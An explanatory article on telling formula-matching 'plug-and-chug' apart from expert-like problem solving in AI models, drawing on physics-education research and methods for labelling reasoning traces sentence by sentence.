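# Detecting plug-and-chug in AI models from how they solve problems

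## Plug-and-chug, and why a correct answer can hide it

In plug-and-chug, the solver picks a formula because its symbols match the quantities in the problem, puts the numbers in and computes, without checking that the formula applies. Physics teachers use the term for a habit they see in beginners. They contrast it with expert-like problem solving, in which the solver first builds a model of the situation, then uses it to choose the principles, data and calculations.

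A model that just matches symbols often gets the same number as one that works out the situation. Most tests of AI language models can't distinguish the two because they only compare the final answer with a key. To tell them apart, a tester has to look at the model's work and know which features to count. Most of the candidate features come from research on how human experts and beginners solve problems, which goes back to the 1970s.

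### The habit in students

Kortemeyer (2025), in *The Boiling-Frog Problem of Physics Education*, describes plug-and-chug as immediately putting numbers into a formula, putting the result into the next formula, and repeating. Working quickly is not a fault in itself, but *Surveying college introductory physics students' attitudes and approaches to problem solving* (2016) reports that many introductory students do this without thinking about whether the principle behind the formula applies.

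In *An investigation of introductory physics students' approaches to problem solving*, Walsh, Howard and Bowe (2007) interviewed 22 first-year students in Dublin as they talked through six mechanics problems. For each problem, students said what it seemed to involve, described a way of tackling it, and then solved it on paper. Three researchers sorted the transcripts independently and revised their categories until they agreed.

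Only two students took what the researchers called a scientific approach. They described the situation in words, named the concepts involved, made a plan and judged the result against what they expected. Twelve used plug-and-chug, three of them in a structured way, with some coherent physics linking the variables. The other nine focused on the listed quantities and looked for an equation to put them in. Two others tried to recall a similar problem from class. The remaining six had no clear approach and combined the given numbers more or less at random.

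One problem asked how fast a dropped watermelon is going when it lands, and gave its mass, which isn't needed. A student in the unstructured group began by listing the known quantities, including the mass. A physics instructor interviewed for comparison stated the assumption that the melon fell from rest and started from conservation of energy, which none of the students did. Yet most of the students who picked equations by trial and error got the right speed. They did much worse on a problem about a slow cyclist accelerating to catch a faster one. Many worked out how long the slow cyclist needs to match the other's speed, but forgot that the faster one keeps moving in the meantime.

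In the same year, Jonathan Tuminaro and Edward Redish described the habit step by step, based on watching students in an algebra-based course at the University of Maryland. They called it "recursive plug-and-chug" and treated it as an epistemic game, their term for a pattern of activity that uses a limited kind of knowledge. The student picks the quantity that the problem asks for, finds an equation containing it and looks at what else the equation contains. If the problem gives all the other quantities, the student calculates. If one is missing, it becomes the new target and the search starts again. No step requires any understanding of the physical situation. The Maryland students often failed to use knowledge they later showed they had, so plug-and-chug is probably better understood as a way of working that solvers fall into than as a measure of what they know.

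Plug-and-chug can even be sensible. A novice who thinks the goal is to get a number will see finding an equation as the efficient way to do it. *Problem Solving and Learning Physics* (1997), written for American physics teachers in the FEd Newsletter, treats plug-and-chug as reasonable given that goal.

### What plug-and-chug is not

Plug-and-chug is different from memorisation. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) defines memorisation as reproducing a previously seen sequence of tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes) almost exactly, which typically works only if the wording has barely changed. A memorised answer fails when the numbers in a problem change, but a plug-and-chug solver can still compute with the new ones. Plug-and-chug fails when the situation changes but the symbols stay the same.

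A solver can also get a wrong answer by making an arithmetic slip while carrying out an excellent plan, as the scientific solvers in Dublin sometimes did. Whether an answer is right is therefore only weak evidence of whether the solver used plug-and-chug.

A good solver using a formula that fits can be hard to tell from one who depends on plug-and-chug. Walsh and colleagues noticed that students capable of the scientific approach also put numbers into a formula when a problem needed nothing more. Students who depended on plug-and-chug could not switch to the scientific approach when the formula didn't work. On an easy problem, both kinds of student may write the same few lines. An expert can see at a glance that a formula applies and leave no sign of having checked.

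### A braking car

A car travelling at 20 m/s brakes at a steady 4 m/s². How far does it travel in the first 4 seconds of braking? The standard formula for constant acceleration, x = vt − ½at², gives 20 × 4 − ½ × 4 × 4² = 80 − 32 = 48 m, which is right.

If we change the time in the question to 10 seconds, the formula gives 200 − 200 = 0 m, which would put the car back where it started braking, but brakes cannot drive a car backwards. The speed falls by 4 m/s every second, so the car stops after 5 seconds, having covered 50 m, and stays there. The formula holds only while the deceleration is constant, and the deceleration ends when the car stops.

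| Time | Formula | Actual position |
|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 48 m | 48 m |
| 6 s | 48 m | 50 m |
| 10 s | 0 m | 50 m |

A solver who first asks whether the car stops gets every row right. A solver who matches v, a and t to the formula gets only the first row right, so the two solvers' answers differ on the 10-second question but not on the 4-second one. The error on the 6-second question is harder to notice. A solver who computes first and then glances at the result might see that 0 m is absurd for the 10-second question, but 48 m looks reasonable for the 6-second one.

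It might also get full marks. Final-answer grading checks only whether the end result matches a key, and graders usually leave some room for rounding. *Symbolic or Numerical?* (Dan, Cai and Wang, 2025) tested DeepSeek models on university physics problems and accepted any answer within 5% of the key. The wrong 48 m at 6 seconds is only 4% off, so it would pass under that rule.

*Skepticism vs. Convenience* (2026) reports a case similar to the braking car. With a chatbot's help, nearly all the students correctly solved a problem on the Doppler effect, the change in a wave's frequency when the source or the observer moves. Using only their notes, they then tried a second problem in which the source moved instead of the observer, which changes the formula. A majority got it wrong. The course had not taught the formula, so the students can't be blamed much for this, but their correct answers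 to the first problem were a poor guide to what they understood.

AI models' answers to ordinary textbook problems now provide little information about how the models solve them. In *Assessing AI in Introductory Physics Problem Solving*, Bralin and Rebello (2026) gave OpenAI's o4-mini, by now an old model, end-of-chapter problems from a standard university textbook. It solved about 90% of them, and 96% of the text-only ones. With so few wrong answers, almost all differences in method are between solutions that reach the right answer, so checking the answers rarely reveals them.

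### Problems that suit plug-and-chug, and problems that do not

Textbook exercises are part of the reason. They have a definite goal and usually supply the numbers the solver needs. *AI Reasoning Models for Problem Solving in Physics* (Bralin, 2025) repeats a common complaint that such exercises encourage students to look for formulas and worked examples instead of the underlying concepts.

Exercises of this kind are well-structured problems. Herbert Simon's *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973) lists criteria for such problems, including a definite test for any proposed solution, a mechanical way to apply that test, and a representation that covers both the starting point and the goal. An ill-structured problem, such as making a bedroom safe for a toddler, leaves its goal, constraints or permitted methods partly unspecified, so no set procedure solves it. Simon did not think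 the line between the two was sharp, because it depends partly on the solver's abilities. A problem that baffles one solver may be routine for another that has the right procedure.

An under-specified problem may have a clear goal but lack the data needed to reach it. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) gives a definition exact enough to program. It represents a problem as a set of variables, the constraints that link them, the values already given and a target variable. The problem is under-specified if and only if the target's value does not follow from the constraints and the given values. In the paper's example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the question is how many she has now. The constraint is y = x₀ − x₁, with x₁ = 1. Finding y requires x₀, so the useful question to ask is how many eggs Janet had at the start. An ambiguous problem, by contrast, has several possible readings,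 and a solver may be able to solve each of them.

Wang, Burkholder and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Potential and Pitfalls of ChatGPT in Science and Engineering Problem-Solving*, distinguish whether a problem is practical from whether it supplies the data needed to solve it. They give two practical problems as examples. In the first, the solver must work out how strong a rope must be to drag logs up a hill, given the weight of the heaviest log, the friction coefficient and the slope. In the second, the solver must work out how strong a wall mount must be to stop a dresser tipping over when a child climbs the drawers. This problem includes no numbers, so the solver has to decide which weights and distances matter before looking for them.

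A solver cannot match symbols to numbers that are not there. Ringenberg and VanLehn, in *Does Solving Ill-Defined Physics Problems Elicit More Learning than Conventional Problem Solving?*, designed a teaching experiment around this. A skateboarder slides along a rail and falls off the end onto a mattress; how fast is she going just before she lands? One group of students would get the quantities with the question. The other would have to request them, which is hard to do sensibly without a principle in mind. Energy conservation, for instance, calls for the height of the rail and her speed as she leaves it. (They call such problems "ill-defined"; in the terms used here they are under-specified.)

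Replacing numbers with letters seems to help students identify the principle behind a problem. *The Comparisons of Quantitative and Qualitative Problems on Students' Physics Achievement* (Gok, 2017) randomly split 80 first-year students in half for a final exam and gave both halves similar mechanics problems, with numbers for one half and only letters for the other. About 10% of the students given numbers identified the governing principle, compared with 35% of those given letters.

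### Where a model's work is visible

Sometimes a plug-and-chug solver still answers correctly after the question is changed, and only the work reveals the method. Kortemeyer uses a problem in which a 60 kg woman stands on a scale in an elevator. The elevator and scale have a combined mass of 815 kg, and the cable pulls with 9410 N. The solver must find what the scale reads, and what it would read on the Moon with the same pull. A plug-and-chug solver computes the acceleration, puts it into a second formula and gets 645 N, then repeats the routine with lunar gravity and gets 645 N again. Both answers are right. A solver who keeps the symbols finds that the reading is the cable tension times the woman's share of the total mass. Gravity cancels out, so the Moon question needs no further calculation.

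The last part does catch some plug-and-chug solvers. It replaces the woman with a toddler of one-fifth her mass. The right answer is 137 N because the total mass changes too, but a solver who just takes one-fifth of 645 N gets 129 N. OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking showed that gravity cancels and answered this part correctly. When Kortemeyer told it to act like an undergraduate, its tone became more casual but its method hardly changed.

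Kortemeyer could judge the method because the model had written out a solution. Many models also produce a reasoning trace, the text a model writes between reading a problem and giving its answer. Tool calls, which a model uses to get a result from another program such as a calculator or a database, leave another kind of record. *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a weather tool that needs a location. If a user asks only "What is the weather?", a model can ask for the city or invent one.

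Nwadike and colleagues count both traces and tool logs as externalised reasoning, meaning intermediate steps that an observer can inspect. An observer can also replay the tool calls and compare the results with what the model wrote. The researchers treat whether a trace reflects the computation that produced the answer as a separate question to test.

### When a feature of the work is informative

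A process measure is a score that a tester computes from how a solver worked rather than from the result. Inventing one is easier than finding a meaningful one. Dan and colleagues looked at whether a model puts in numbers at every step or works in symbols until the end. They illustrate the two patterns with a worker pushing a crate across a floor. One solution computes the work done by the push, then the change in kinetic energy, and then subtracts. The other derives a single expression and puts in the numbers last. Both use the same energy principle and reach 22 J, so putting in numbers early is not the same as plug-and-chug.

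DeepSeek-R1 favoured symbols more in its correct solutions than in its incorrect ones. R1-distill-Qwen-32B, a smaller model trained on R1's outputs, instead used step-by-step numbers more often in its correct solutions (73.6%) than in its incorrect ones (57.6%). Both results compare right answers with wrong ones, but a tester who already knows that an answer is right needs to compare solvers who plug and chug with solvers who don't. Double-checking arithmetic, for example, could make answers more accurate and still be equally common in both groups.

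What a tester needs is a process signature, a pattern that is more common in expert-like solving than in plug-and-chug. To reveal something that the answer hides, it must be more common *among correct answers*. The likelihood ratio measures how much more common:

likelihood ratio = P(signature, given expert-like and correct) ÷ P(signature, given plug-and-chug and correct)

Here P stands for probability. By Bayes' rule, multiplying the initial odds that a correct solution was expert-like by this ratio gives the odds after the tester sees the signature. Suppose 70% of a model's correct solutions are expert-like and the rest are plug-and-chug, so the initial odds are 70 to 30, or about 2.33. If the signature appears in 90% of the expert-like solutions and 80% of the plug-and-chug ones, the ratio is 1.125. The odds rise to about 2.63, and the probability rises only to 72%. If the signature still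 appears in 90% of the expert-like solutions but in 20% of the plug-and-chug ones, the ratio is 4.5 and the probability rises to 91%.

A missing signature is also informative. In the 90-and-20 case, a correct solution without the signature has only a 23% chance of being expert-like. In the 90-and-80 case the chance is 54%, so even there a missing signature, though rarer, changes the estimate more than a present one.

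The starting odds matter as much as the ratio. Among the Dublin students, two took the scientific approach and twelve used plug-and-chug. If all fourteen got some problem right, seeing a signature with the same strong ratio of 4.5 in one student's work would raise the chance that the student had taken the scientific approach from 14% to 43%, so plug-and-chug would still be more likely.

Some features that look expert-like in people probably have a ratio close to 1 in models, because they appear in nearly every solution, good or bad, and so do little to distinguish them. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, consistently began its solutions by outlining the relevant physics concepts, which students often struggle to do. It still failed 28 of the 40 problems, 14 of them because it modeled the physical situation incorrectly.

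The 90%, 80% and 20% above are invented. To measure the real figures, a tester needs a collection of correct solutions and an independent way to tell which were expert-like. Interviewers can ask students how they reached their answers. For a model, one option is to pair each problem with a version that defeats the rote method, as the 10-second question does for the braking car, and check whether the signature in the first solution predicts success on the second.

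## Qualitative analysis before equations in physicists and students

Early qualitative analysis is the process signature with the longest history. It means reasoning about a problem's objects, forces, causes or regimes before writing equations or numbers. The idea that experts do this and beginners don't comes largely from a few studies in the late 1970s and early 1980s, in which small numbers of people solved mechanics problems while thinking aloud. The transcripts of these sessions, which researchers call protocols, are the closest human equivalent to a model's reasoning trace.

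### One expert and one novice

Simon and Simon (1978), in *Individual differences in solving physics problems*, compared one expert with one novice on simple kinematics problems, which concern motion but not its causes. According to a review by Chi, Glaser and Rees (1981) in *Expertise in Problem Solving*, both solvers broadly did the same thing, recalling equations and solving them. The expert was about four times as fast and often gave a result without mentioning the formula. The novice usually stated the formula, rearranged it and then put in the values.

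The Simons credited their expert with "physical intuition". At about the same time, John McDermott and Jill Larkin divided a solution into four stages, in which the solver reads the problem, sketches the situation, analyses it qualitatively and then writes equations. In the third stage, the solver turns a picture of ropes and blocks into one of forces, momenta or energies, many of which the problem text doesn't mention. Larkin later suggested that experts go through all four stages and novices may skip the third.

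Analyzing a problem qualitatively first might help because a solver with a clear picture of the situation can derive equations from it, check results against it and notice unstated facts. Paige and Simon observed in 1966 that some people could see at once that the situations in some algebra problems were impossible.

The Simons found, counterintuitively, that the expert commented on his own problem solving less than the novice did, about once per problem compared with about five times. These comments included noticing errors, announcing plans, saying what an equation meant physically and judging how things were going. Teachers encourage all of these habits, but a tester who counted them as signs of expertise would have ranked the novice above the expert. Chi and colleagues suggest that the expert could tell when a solution was right, or had a second way to check it, and so had few doubts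 to express. That seems plausible for problems this easy, but with only one expert, the difference could also just reflect his manner.

### Working forward and working backward

The two solvers also used equations in different orders. Chi and colleagues illustrate the difference with two formulas:

e = f(a, b)

d = f(c, e)

In the problem, a, b and c are known and d is unknown. A solver working forward starts from the known quantities, using the first formula to get e from a and b, then the second to get d from c and e. A solver working backward starts from d and so picks the second formula first. That formula contains e, which is also unknown, so the solver then picks the first formula to find e.

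Hambrick (1998), summarising a 1980 *Science* paper on experts and novices by Larkin, McDermott and the Simons, gives the physical example of a block sliding down a slope of known length, angle and friction. The problem is to find its speed at the bottom. The block's acceleration is g(sin θ − μ cos θ), where θ is the angle, μ is the friction coefficient and g is the acceleration due to gravity. If it starts from rest, its final speed is √(2 × acceleration × length). The angle and the friction coefficient correspond to a and b, the acceleration to e, the length to c and the speed to d. The expert works out the acceleration first, while the novice starts with an equation for the final speed and finds that it requires the acceleration.

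Working backward closely resembles the recursive plug-and-chug that Tuminaro and Redish saw in Maryland. It is also a form of means-ends analysis, in which a solver compares the goal with what is available and sets a subgoal to close the gap. Oddly, this makes the novice look more purposeful than the expert, who calculates whatever he can. Chi and colleagues think the expert can do this on a simple problem because he knows that direct calculation will reach the answer, or has a stored routine for that type of problem.

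On harder problems, Larkin found that experts return to means-ends analysis, with more sophisticated planning. This makes sense because a hard problem may offer many quantities that a solver could calculate but doesn't need, and the solver can only tell which ones matter by considering the goal. VanLehn (1988), in *Problem Solving and Cognitive Skill Acquisition*, summarises a common view that becoming an expert means replacing search with recognition. If that is right, an expert who doesn't recognise a problem has to search like anyone else. Working backward is therefore poor evidence of plug-and-chug unless the tester knows how hard the problem was for that solver.

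### Programs that put equations in an expert's order

Working forward isn't good evidence of understanding either. The Simons wrote a small program to imitate each of their two solvers. Both programs were production systems, or collections of if-then rules. They stored each formula as a list of variables and each problem as a list of known and wanted variables. The expert program looked for a formula with only one unknown and marked that unknown as solved. The novice program looked for a formula that contained the wanted variable.

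The two programs had basically the same formulas and did no algebra. They had no sketch or description of the situation, yet they reproduced the order in which the two people chose equations quite well. Matching symbols, the core of plug-and-chug, was enough to produce an expert's sequence of equations. The human expert may still have worked differently, because the Simons designed the programs to imitate only the choice of equations and left out the rest of the protocols, including any analysis at the start.

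Larkin, McDermott and colleagues extended the approach in 1980 to problems about forces and energy. Their expert program used a little information about the situation to choose equations. If it knew the acceleration a and the time t, it used x = ½at² for an object falling or rolling from rest and v = at for anything else, as the human experts tended to do.

Larkin then wrote a program called Able, which started by working backward and learned from its successes. Each time it used an equation to find a quantity, it stored a rule that this quantity could be found whenever the others in the equation were known. With practice it began working forward, without learning anything more about the physical situations. Able learned each rule from a single success, which is unrealistic for people, but a student who has done enough exercises of one type could plausibly come to resemble an expert in a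 similar way.

Other programs of the period did analyse problems qualitatively. Johan de Kleer's Newton (1977), which solved problems about blocks sliding on curved tracks, began by working out what might happen. On an upward slope the block could keep going or slide back, and at a crest it could slide down the other side or fly off. This analysis was enough to solve some simple problems, and for the rest the program used it to choose which sections of track to analyse with formulas. Gordon Novak's Isaac, which solved problems about objects at rest, wrote every possible balance-of-forces equation at each point of contact without first analysing the forces qualitatively, and so produced many more equations than it needed.

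Qualitative analysis is useful partly because it rules out equations. In a kinematics exercise with only a few candidate formulas, there is little to rule out, which may be why the Simons' programs did so well without qualitative analysis.

### Two professors, two students and five problems

In the first of their own studies, Chi and colleagues looked for qualitative analysis directly. Two physics professors and two first-year physics majors, both A students, thought aloud while solving five mechanics problems from a standard university textbook. The problems involved forces and were harder than the ones the Simons used. One professor made errors on two of the five problems, while one student, K.W., got four and a half right.

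Almost nothing the researchers counted distinguished the professors from the students. The number of equations varied more between problems than between people. A professor, R.E., and the weaker student, C.H., drew the most force diagrams. In another of the eight studies, four novices drew an average of 4.7 diagrams for a single problem, while four experts averaged 1.0. Three of the novices got that problem wrong, so drawing many diagrams may be a sign of difficulty.

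Pauses between equations were just as ambiguous. Larkin found that her expert produced equations in quick bursts, and she took this to mean that experts store related equations together in memory. In the new protocols, the students seemed to produce more bursts than the professors. The students explained that when they got stuck, they wrote down every related equation they could think of and looked through them for hints.

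To study the qualitative analysis, the researchers divided each protocol into episodes, stretches of work with a single function. They classified each episode as drawing diagrams, writing equations or manipulating equations, and put everything else under qualitative analysis. Because that last category included planning and checking, they also counted inferences, statements that added information not given in the problem.

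| Average | Professors | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Time per correct solution | 8.96 min | 4.16 min |
| Inferences | 12.75 | 10.58 |
| Inference episodes per problem | about 2½ | about 1½ |

The difference in time is misleading. C.H. solved only one problem correctly, a short one, which pulled the students' average down. K.W. averaged 7.01 minutes. R.E. spent a long time on one problem calculating a value he didn't need.

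Neither difference in inferences was statistically significant. With two people in each group, only a very large difference would have reached significance, so the professors may well do somewhat more analysis than the students. But the study contradicts the claim that novices skip qualitative analysis, at least for good students.

Both groups also returned to qualitative analysis in the middle of their solutions, which casts doubt on the order of the stages. A tester who reads only the opening would therefore miss some of this analysis. VanLehn likewise warns that understanding a problem and searching for its solution often alternate or blend together. The thesis *Complex problem-solving using conceptual and formal knowledge* hypothesizes that experts follow an orderly sequence of phases only on easy problems, for which they can retrieve a well-practised method.

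Chi and colleagues concluded that protocols are a poor way to find out what solvers know. The important difference in their data was in the quality of the inferences. Students were more likely than professors to make a wrong inference or miss a necessary one. Missing inferences were hard to spot because the researchers could find them only by comparing a student's protocol with a professor's.

### A block on a slope

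In one of the five problems, a block slides down a slope of angle φ at constant speed. It then starts up the same slope with speed v₀, and the task is to find how far it goes before it stops.

On the way down, the speed is constant, so the forces along the slope must cancel. Gravity pulls the block down the slope with force mg sin φ, where m is its mass, so friction must also equal mg sin φ. On the way up, friction has the same size but points the other way, because it always opposes the motion. Gravity and friction now both pull the block down the slope:

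total force = mg sin φ + mg sin φ = 2mg sin φ

The block therefore slows at a rate of 2g sin φ. It stops when v₀² − 2(2g sin φ)x = 0, so the distance is

x = v₀² / (4g sin φ)

This solution never uses the coefficient of friction, μ.

R.E., the professor, took a longer route through this textbook problem. He began by saying that there must be friction, since otherwise the block would accelerate, and that the angle must be related to the coefficient of friction "somehow". He drew the forces, wrote the equations and found that μ = tan φ. On the second part, he admitted to "sort of fishing here for a minute". He then worked backward, picking v² = v₀² + 2ax because it connected several quantities of interest and remarking that he didn't know a but could easily find it.

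The neatest piece of qualitative analysis in R.E.'s protocol came after the equations, as a check. He found the acceleration by algebra, then explained that it had to be 2g sin φ because friction, which had exactly balanced gravity's pull along the slope on the way down, acted in the same direction as gravity on the way up.

C.H., the student, also began well. He drew the slope and said that constant velocity means the forces add up to "zilch", so there had to be friction. He wrote down the forces, including friction as μmg cos φ, and chose the same equation of motion as R.E. He said at first that friction alone would determine the acceleration, which is wrong, but after another diagram he correctly found a = g(sin φ + μ cos φ). Then he lost a factor of 2 and ended with

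x = v₀² / [g(sin φ + μ cos φ)]

C.H.'s answer is too large by a factor of two and still contains μ, which the problem doesn't give. He had all the equations he needed to replace μ. Chi and colleagues think he didn't because he had never inferred that μ and φ were related, as R.E. had in his opening remarks. Both solvers analysed the situation before writing any equations and worked out from the constant speed that there must be friction, so a tester who only checked for early qualitative analysis would give them the same mark.

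A little more analysis at the end would have exposed the error. For a 30° slope and a starting speed of 7 m/s, the right answer is 2.5 m. C.H.'s formula, with the correct value of μ, gives 5 m. The block would go that far without friction, so the distance with friction must be shorter.

### Sorting problems without solving them

Because protocols had revealed so little about knowledge, the same University of Pittsburgh laboratory tried a task that involved no solving. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) gave 24 textbook problems on cards to eight advanced PhD students in physics and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. Without using pencil and paper, each person had to group the problems by how they would solve them.

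Both groups made between eight and nine piles on average, but the piles were very different. All eight undergraduates put a problem about a merry-go-round in the same pile as one about a rotating disk, and seven put two problems about blocks on slopes together. The PhD students tended to group problems by the physical law used to solve them. Six of the eight paired two problems that looked nothing alike but both required conservation of energy.

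The experts also took longer on the first sort, about 45 seconds per problem against 30 for the undergraduates. An expert may answer short exercises faster than a novice, but here the only task was to decide what kind of problem each one was.

For a second experiment, Chi and colleagues wrote 20 problems in which the objects and the governing law varied separately. In one pair, a man lowers himself on a rope that runs over a pulley and is tied to a lighter block. The solver must find either the tension in the rope, which calls for Newton's second law, or the man's speed when he hits the ground, which calls for conservation of energy. A novice sorted the 20 problems by their objects and keywords. A professor, who had already spent considerable time thinking about how to solve them, sorted all but one by the law the researchers intended. A fourth-year undergraduate sorted by law but then split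 those groups by object, making separate piles for force problems with springs and force problems with pulleys. The paper gives only one person's sort for each level of skill, so the results are better read as an illustration than as a test.

The novice did label one pile "Conservation of Energy", but it contained two problems the researchers had included as a trap. These mentioned energy in the text but depended mainly on conservation of momentum. A solver can easily name a principle by matching words in the problem.

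A better sign may be whether a solver says when a principle applies. In another of the eight studies in *Expertise in Problem Solving*, Chi and colleagues asked two graduate students and two novices to talk for three minutes about each of 20 physics concepts. One graduate student made 22 statements about conservation of energy, 10 of which gave conditions for using it, such as that the slope must be smooth. The other gave conditions in 9 of 21 statements. Together, the two novices gave one condition in 35 statements. This is about as close as the early research comes to measuring whether solvers check that a principle applies, which plug-and-chug leaves out, but only four people took part and none was solving a problem.

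Experts and novices seem to notice much the same words in a problem. When six experts and six novices circled the words that helped them judge how difficult a problem was, the two groups agreed on a core set of words in 19 of 20 problems. But the experts inferred more from those words. "Frictionless", for example, suggested a conservation law to them.

There is fairly good evidence that experts recognise the underlying principle in textbook mechanics problems. In the main sorting experiment, which had sixteen participants, experts and students sorted the problems very differently. The evidence that experts write more analysis before their equations is much weaker. The sorting experiment suggests that one reason is that experts can identify the principle in under a minute and then have little need to mention it.

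Most of these studies also have a design flaw. As VanLehn explains, researchers typically gave experts and novices the same problems, which the experts found easy. A difference between the groups might therefore come from expertise or just from familiarity with those problems. Comparing experts with novices also can't show that analysing first causes better solutions. To test that, researchers have to make novices analyse first and see whether their solutions improve, as Dufresne and colleagues later did.

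### Problems without a familiar routine

Problems that are unfamiliar even to experts partly avoid this flaw. In 1983 James Voss, Sherman Tyler and Laurie Yengo asked people to imagine being the Soviet minister of agriculture and having to raise crop production after several poor years. The problem is ill-structured because it doesn't specify what would count as a solution or what the minister may do. *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning* (Schunn and Anderson, 1999) describes the results for four groups: political scientists who specialised in the Soviet Union, political scientists who didn't, chemists, and undergraduates taking a course on Soviet domestic policy.

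Both groups of political scientists spent a long time working out what the problem was, then proposed a few abstract solutions. The chemists and undergraduates spent little time defining the problem and proposed many concrete solutions. Only the Soviet specialists backed their proposals with long chains of argument.

The difference in early analysis is clearer here than in the mechanics protocols. The chemists were experienced scientists but did no better than the undergraduates, so early analysis evidently doesn't carry over to every subject. Schunn and Anderson point out, though, that the chemists may have had the skill but lacked the knowledge to use it.

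Schraagen (1989), in *How do experts solve unfamiliar problems*, asked whether experts outside their own field use weak search methods, as novices do, or apply the reasoning they have already learned. Schraagen (1993) asked participants to design a study of what people taste when they drink Coca-Cola, a problem closer to their training than Soviet farming was to the chemists'. Psychology professors, whether or not they specialised in taste and the other senses, generally tried to understand the problem before choosing a type of study and working out the design. Undergraduates were less systematic, as were graduate students from other areas of psychology. The professors from other areas thus seem to have used their usual method on the unfamiliar problem.

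But the specialists' designs were much better. The other professors' designs were logical but had practical problems that made them unlikely to work. A tester who uses early analysis as a sign of method therefore shouldn't also treat it as a sign of quality.

Rivale (2010), in *An Expert Study in Heat Transfer*, compared a routine problem with an ill-defined one. Seven engineering experts thought aloud on both. Their work broadly fitted a five-step method that an earlier teaching project had taken from one expert's account of his own problem solving:

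1. Define the system.
2. Work out how it interacts with its surroundings.
3. Identify the governing principles, such as conservation of energy.
4. Choose the equations that describe this particular case, such as the rate at which heat flows through a material.
5. Solve.

Equations for the particular case come fourth, so the qualitative analysis is roughly where McDermott and Larkin put it. The experts were quicker and more automatic on the routine problem. Knowledge of heat transfer made the most difference after the overall energy balance and before the more specific equations, when a solver has to decide what matters in this case. Rivale did not compare them with novices, so the study doesn't show that beginners work differently.

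Two other studies do compare the groups on less routine tasks. In *Cognitive processes of scientific problem-solving while using simulations*, experts carefully examined the context of science problems built around computer simulations, while most novices skimmed it. The experts also engaged in more cognitive activities, whereas the Simons' expert had said less about his own thinking than the novice. This study and the Simons' measured different things, but together they give reason not to assume that experts always say less or always say more.

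The other study used a laboratory problem in optics. In *Analyzing patterns in experts' approaches to solving experimental problems*, Cancula, Planinšic and Etkina (2015) observed three pairs of expert scientists and one pair of advanced undergraduates. They drew each pair's work as a transition graph, which shows the order of the logical steps as well as how often each occurs. The undergraduates worked very differently from the experts at first but gradually became more like them. If that holds for more than one pair of students, a score averaged over a whole solution would hide much of the difference, and a tester would do better to score the opening separately.

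## Measuring early analysis in a model's reasoning trace

To score the opening of a model's solution, a tester has to decide which sentences are analysis and which are calculation. Chi and colleagues did this by hand for a few transcripts. A single reasoning trace can contain hundreds of sentences, so researchers now use language models for most of the labelling.

The labels come from Alan Schoenfeld, who in the 1980s studied hundreds of hours of videotape of students thinking aloud about unfamiliar mathematics problems. He divided each session into episodes of reading, analysing, planning, implementing, exploring and verifying. According to *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), he found that many students started exploring as soon as they had read a problem, without analysing it or making a plan, and so failed problems they had the knowledge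 to solve. These students explored at random, whereas a plug-and-chug solver commits to a formula straight away, but both skip working out what the situation is.

### Labelling a trace sentence by sentence

Li, Zhang and colleagues applied Schoenfeld's episodes to DeepSeek-R1, an open model whose reasoning traces anyone can read. A larger study from the same University of Maryland group followed. In it, Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, labelled the output of 15 models with a method they call ThinkARM:

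1. Split the model's response into sentences.
2. Give a batch of sentences to a model grader, a language model that labels another model's work. The grader also receives the problem, the earlier text with its labels, and a guidebook that defines each label and gives examples.
3. Have the grader justify and choose one label for each sentence.
4. Join the batches into one sequence of labels for the whole response.

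The guidebook has eight labels. The examples here are invented and use the braking car.

| Label | What the sentence does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Restates the problem | The car is travelling at 20 m/s. |
| Analyze | Explains or infers something with confidence, without calculating | Once the car stops, it stays where it is. |
| Plan | Announces the next step | Next, I need the stopping time. |
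| Implement | Substitutes values or calculates | 20 ÷ 4 = 5. |
| Explore | Suggests an idea tentatively | Maybe energy conservation would be quicker. |
| Verify | Checks a result or a method | Let me double-check the 5 seconds. |
| Monitor | Marks a pause or hesitation | Hmm, wait. |
| Answer | States an answer to the problem | The car travels 48 m. |

Monitor is a later addition to Schoenfeld's original six categories. Li, Fan and colleagues added Answer because developers train models to finish with an answer in a set format.

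Some of the boundaries between labels are subtle. Introducing a new variable counts as Analyze, but setting a variable equal to 1 counts as Implement. A conclusion that follows directly from a calculation also counts as Implement, even if it contains no numbers. The grader therefore needs context, because "The car is still moving" could get either label depending on the sentence before it.

Li, Zhang and colleagues also labeled each paragraph as General (the main attempt), Explore (a detour) or Verify (checking). They did this because sentence labels alone don't show whether a model is planning and calculating to find an answer or to check one it already has. The larger study dropped the paragraph labels to keep the method simple. That probably matters little for the opening of a trace, where there is usually no answer to check yet.

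*Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) instructs its grader to start a new segment whenever the kind of thinking changes, even in the middle of a sentence, instead of labeling whole sentences. This would help with a sentence such as "the car stops after 20 ÷ 4 = 5 seconds, so the formula still applies", which contains both a calculation and an inference. But two graders can then disagree about where a segment begins as well as about its label.

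### How well the labellers agree

In the DeepSeek-R1 study, two researchers each labelled five responses and used the experience to revise the guidebook. Three trained labellers then labelled the rest. Altogether, people labelled 3,087 sentences in R1's solutions to 38 problems from the SAT, an American college admission test.

Li, Zhang and colleagues then tested whether models could label the sentences too. With only a basic prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave the same label as the human labellers for about 60% of sentences. With the guidebook and some examples, this rose to 68%. On a test set of 30% of the data, they report 80.5% for the same model and type of prompt. The gap between 68% and 80.5% is too large to be chance, so something probably differed between the two tests, and the higher figure deserves some caution.

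Two labellers will agree on some sentences by luck, especially when one label is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. For GPT-4.1 on the test set it was 0.76.

For ThinkARM, people labelled every sentence in the responses to nine of the problems, 7,067 sentences in total. GPT-5's labels matched theirs on 86.3% of sentences. Chance would have produced about 20.3% agreement, so kappa was (0.863 − 0.203) ÷ (1 − 0.203), or about 0.83. GPT-4.1 did almost as well, and Gemini-2.5-Pro had a kappa of 0.76. Li, Fan and colleagues chose GPT-5 to label everything else.

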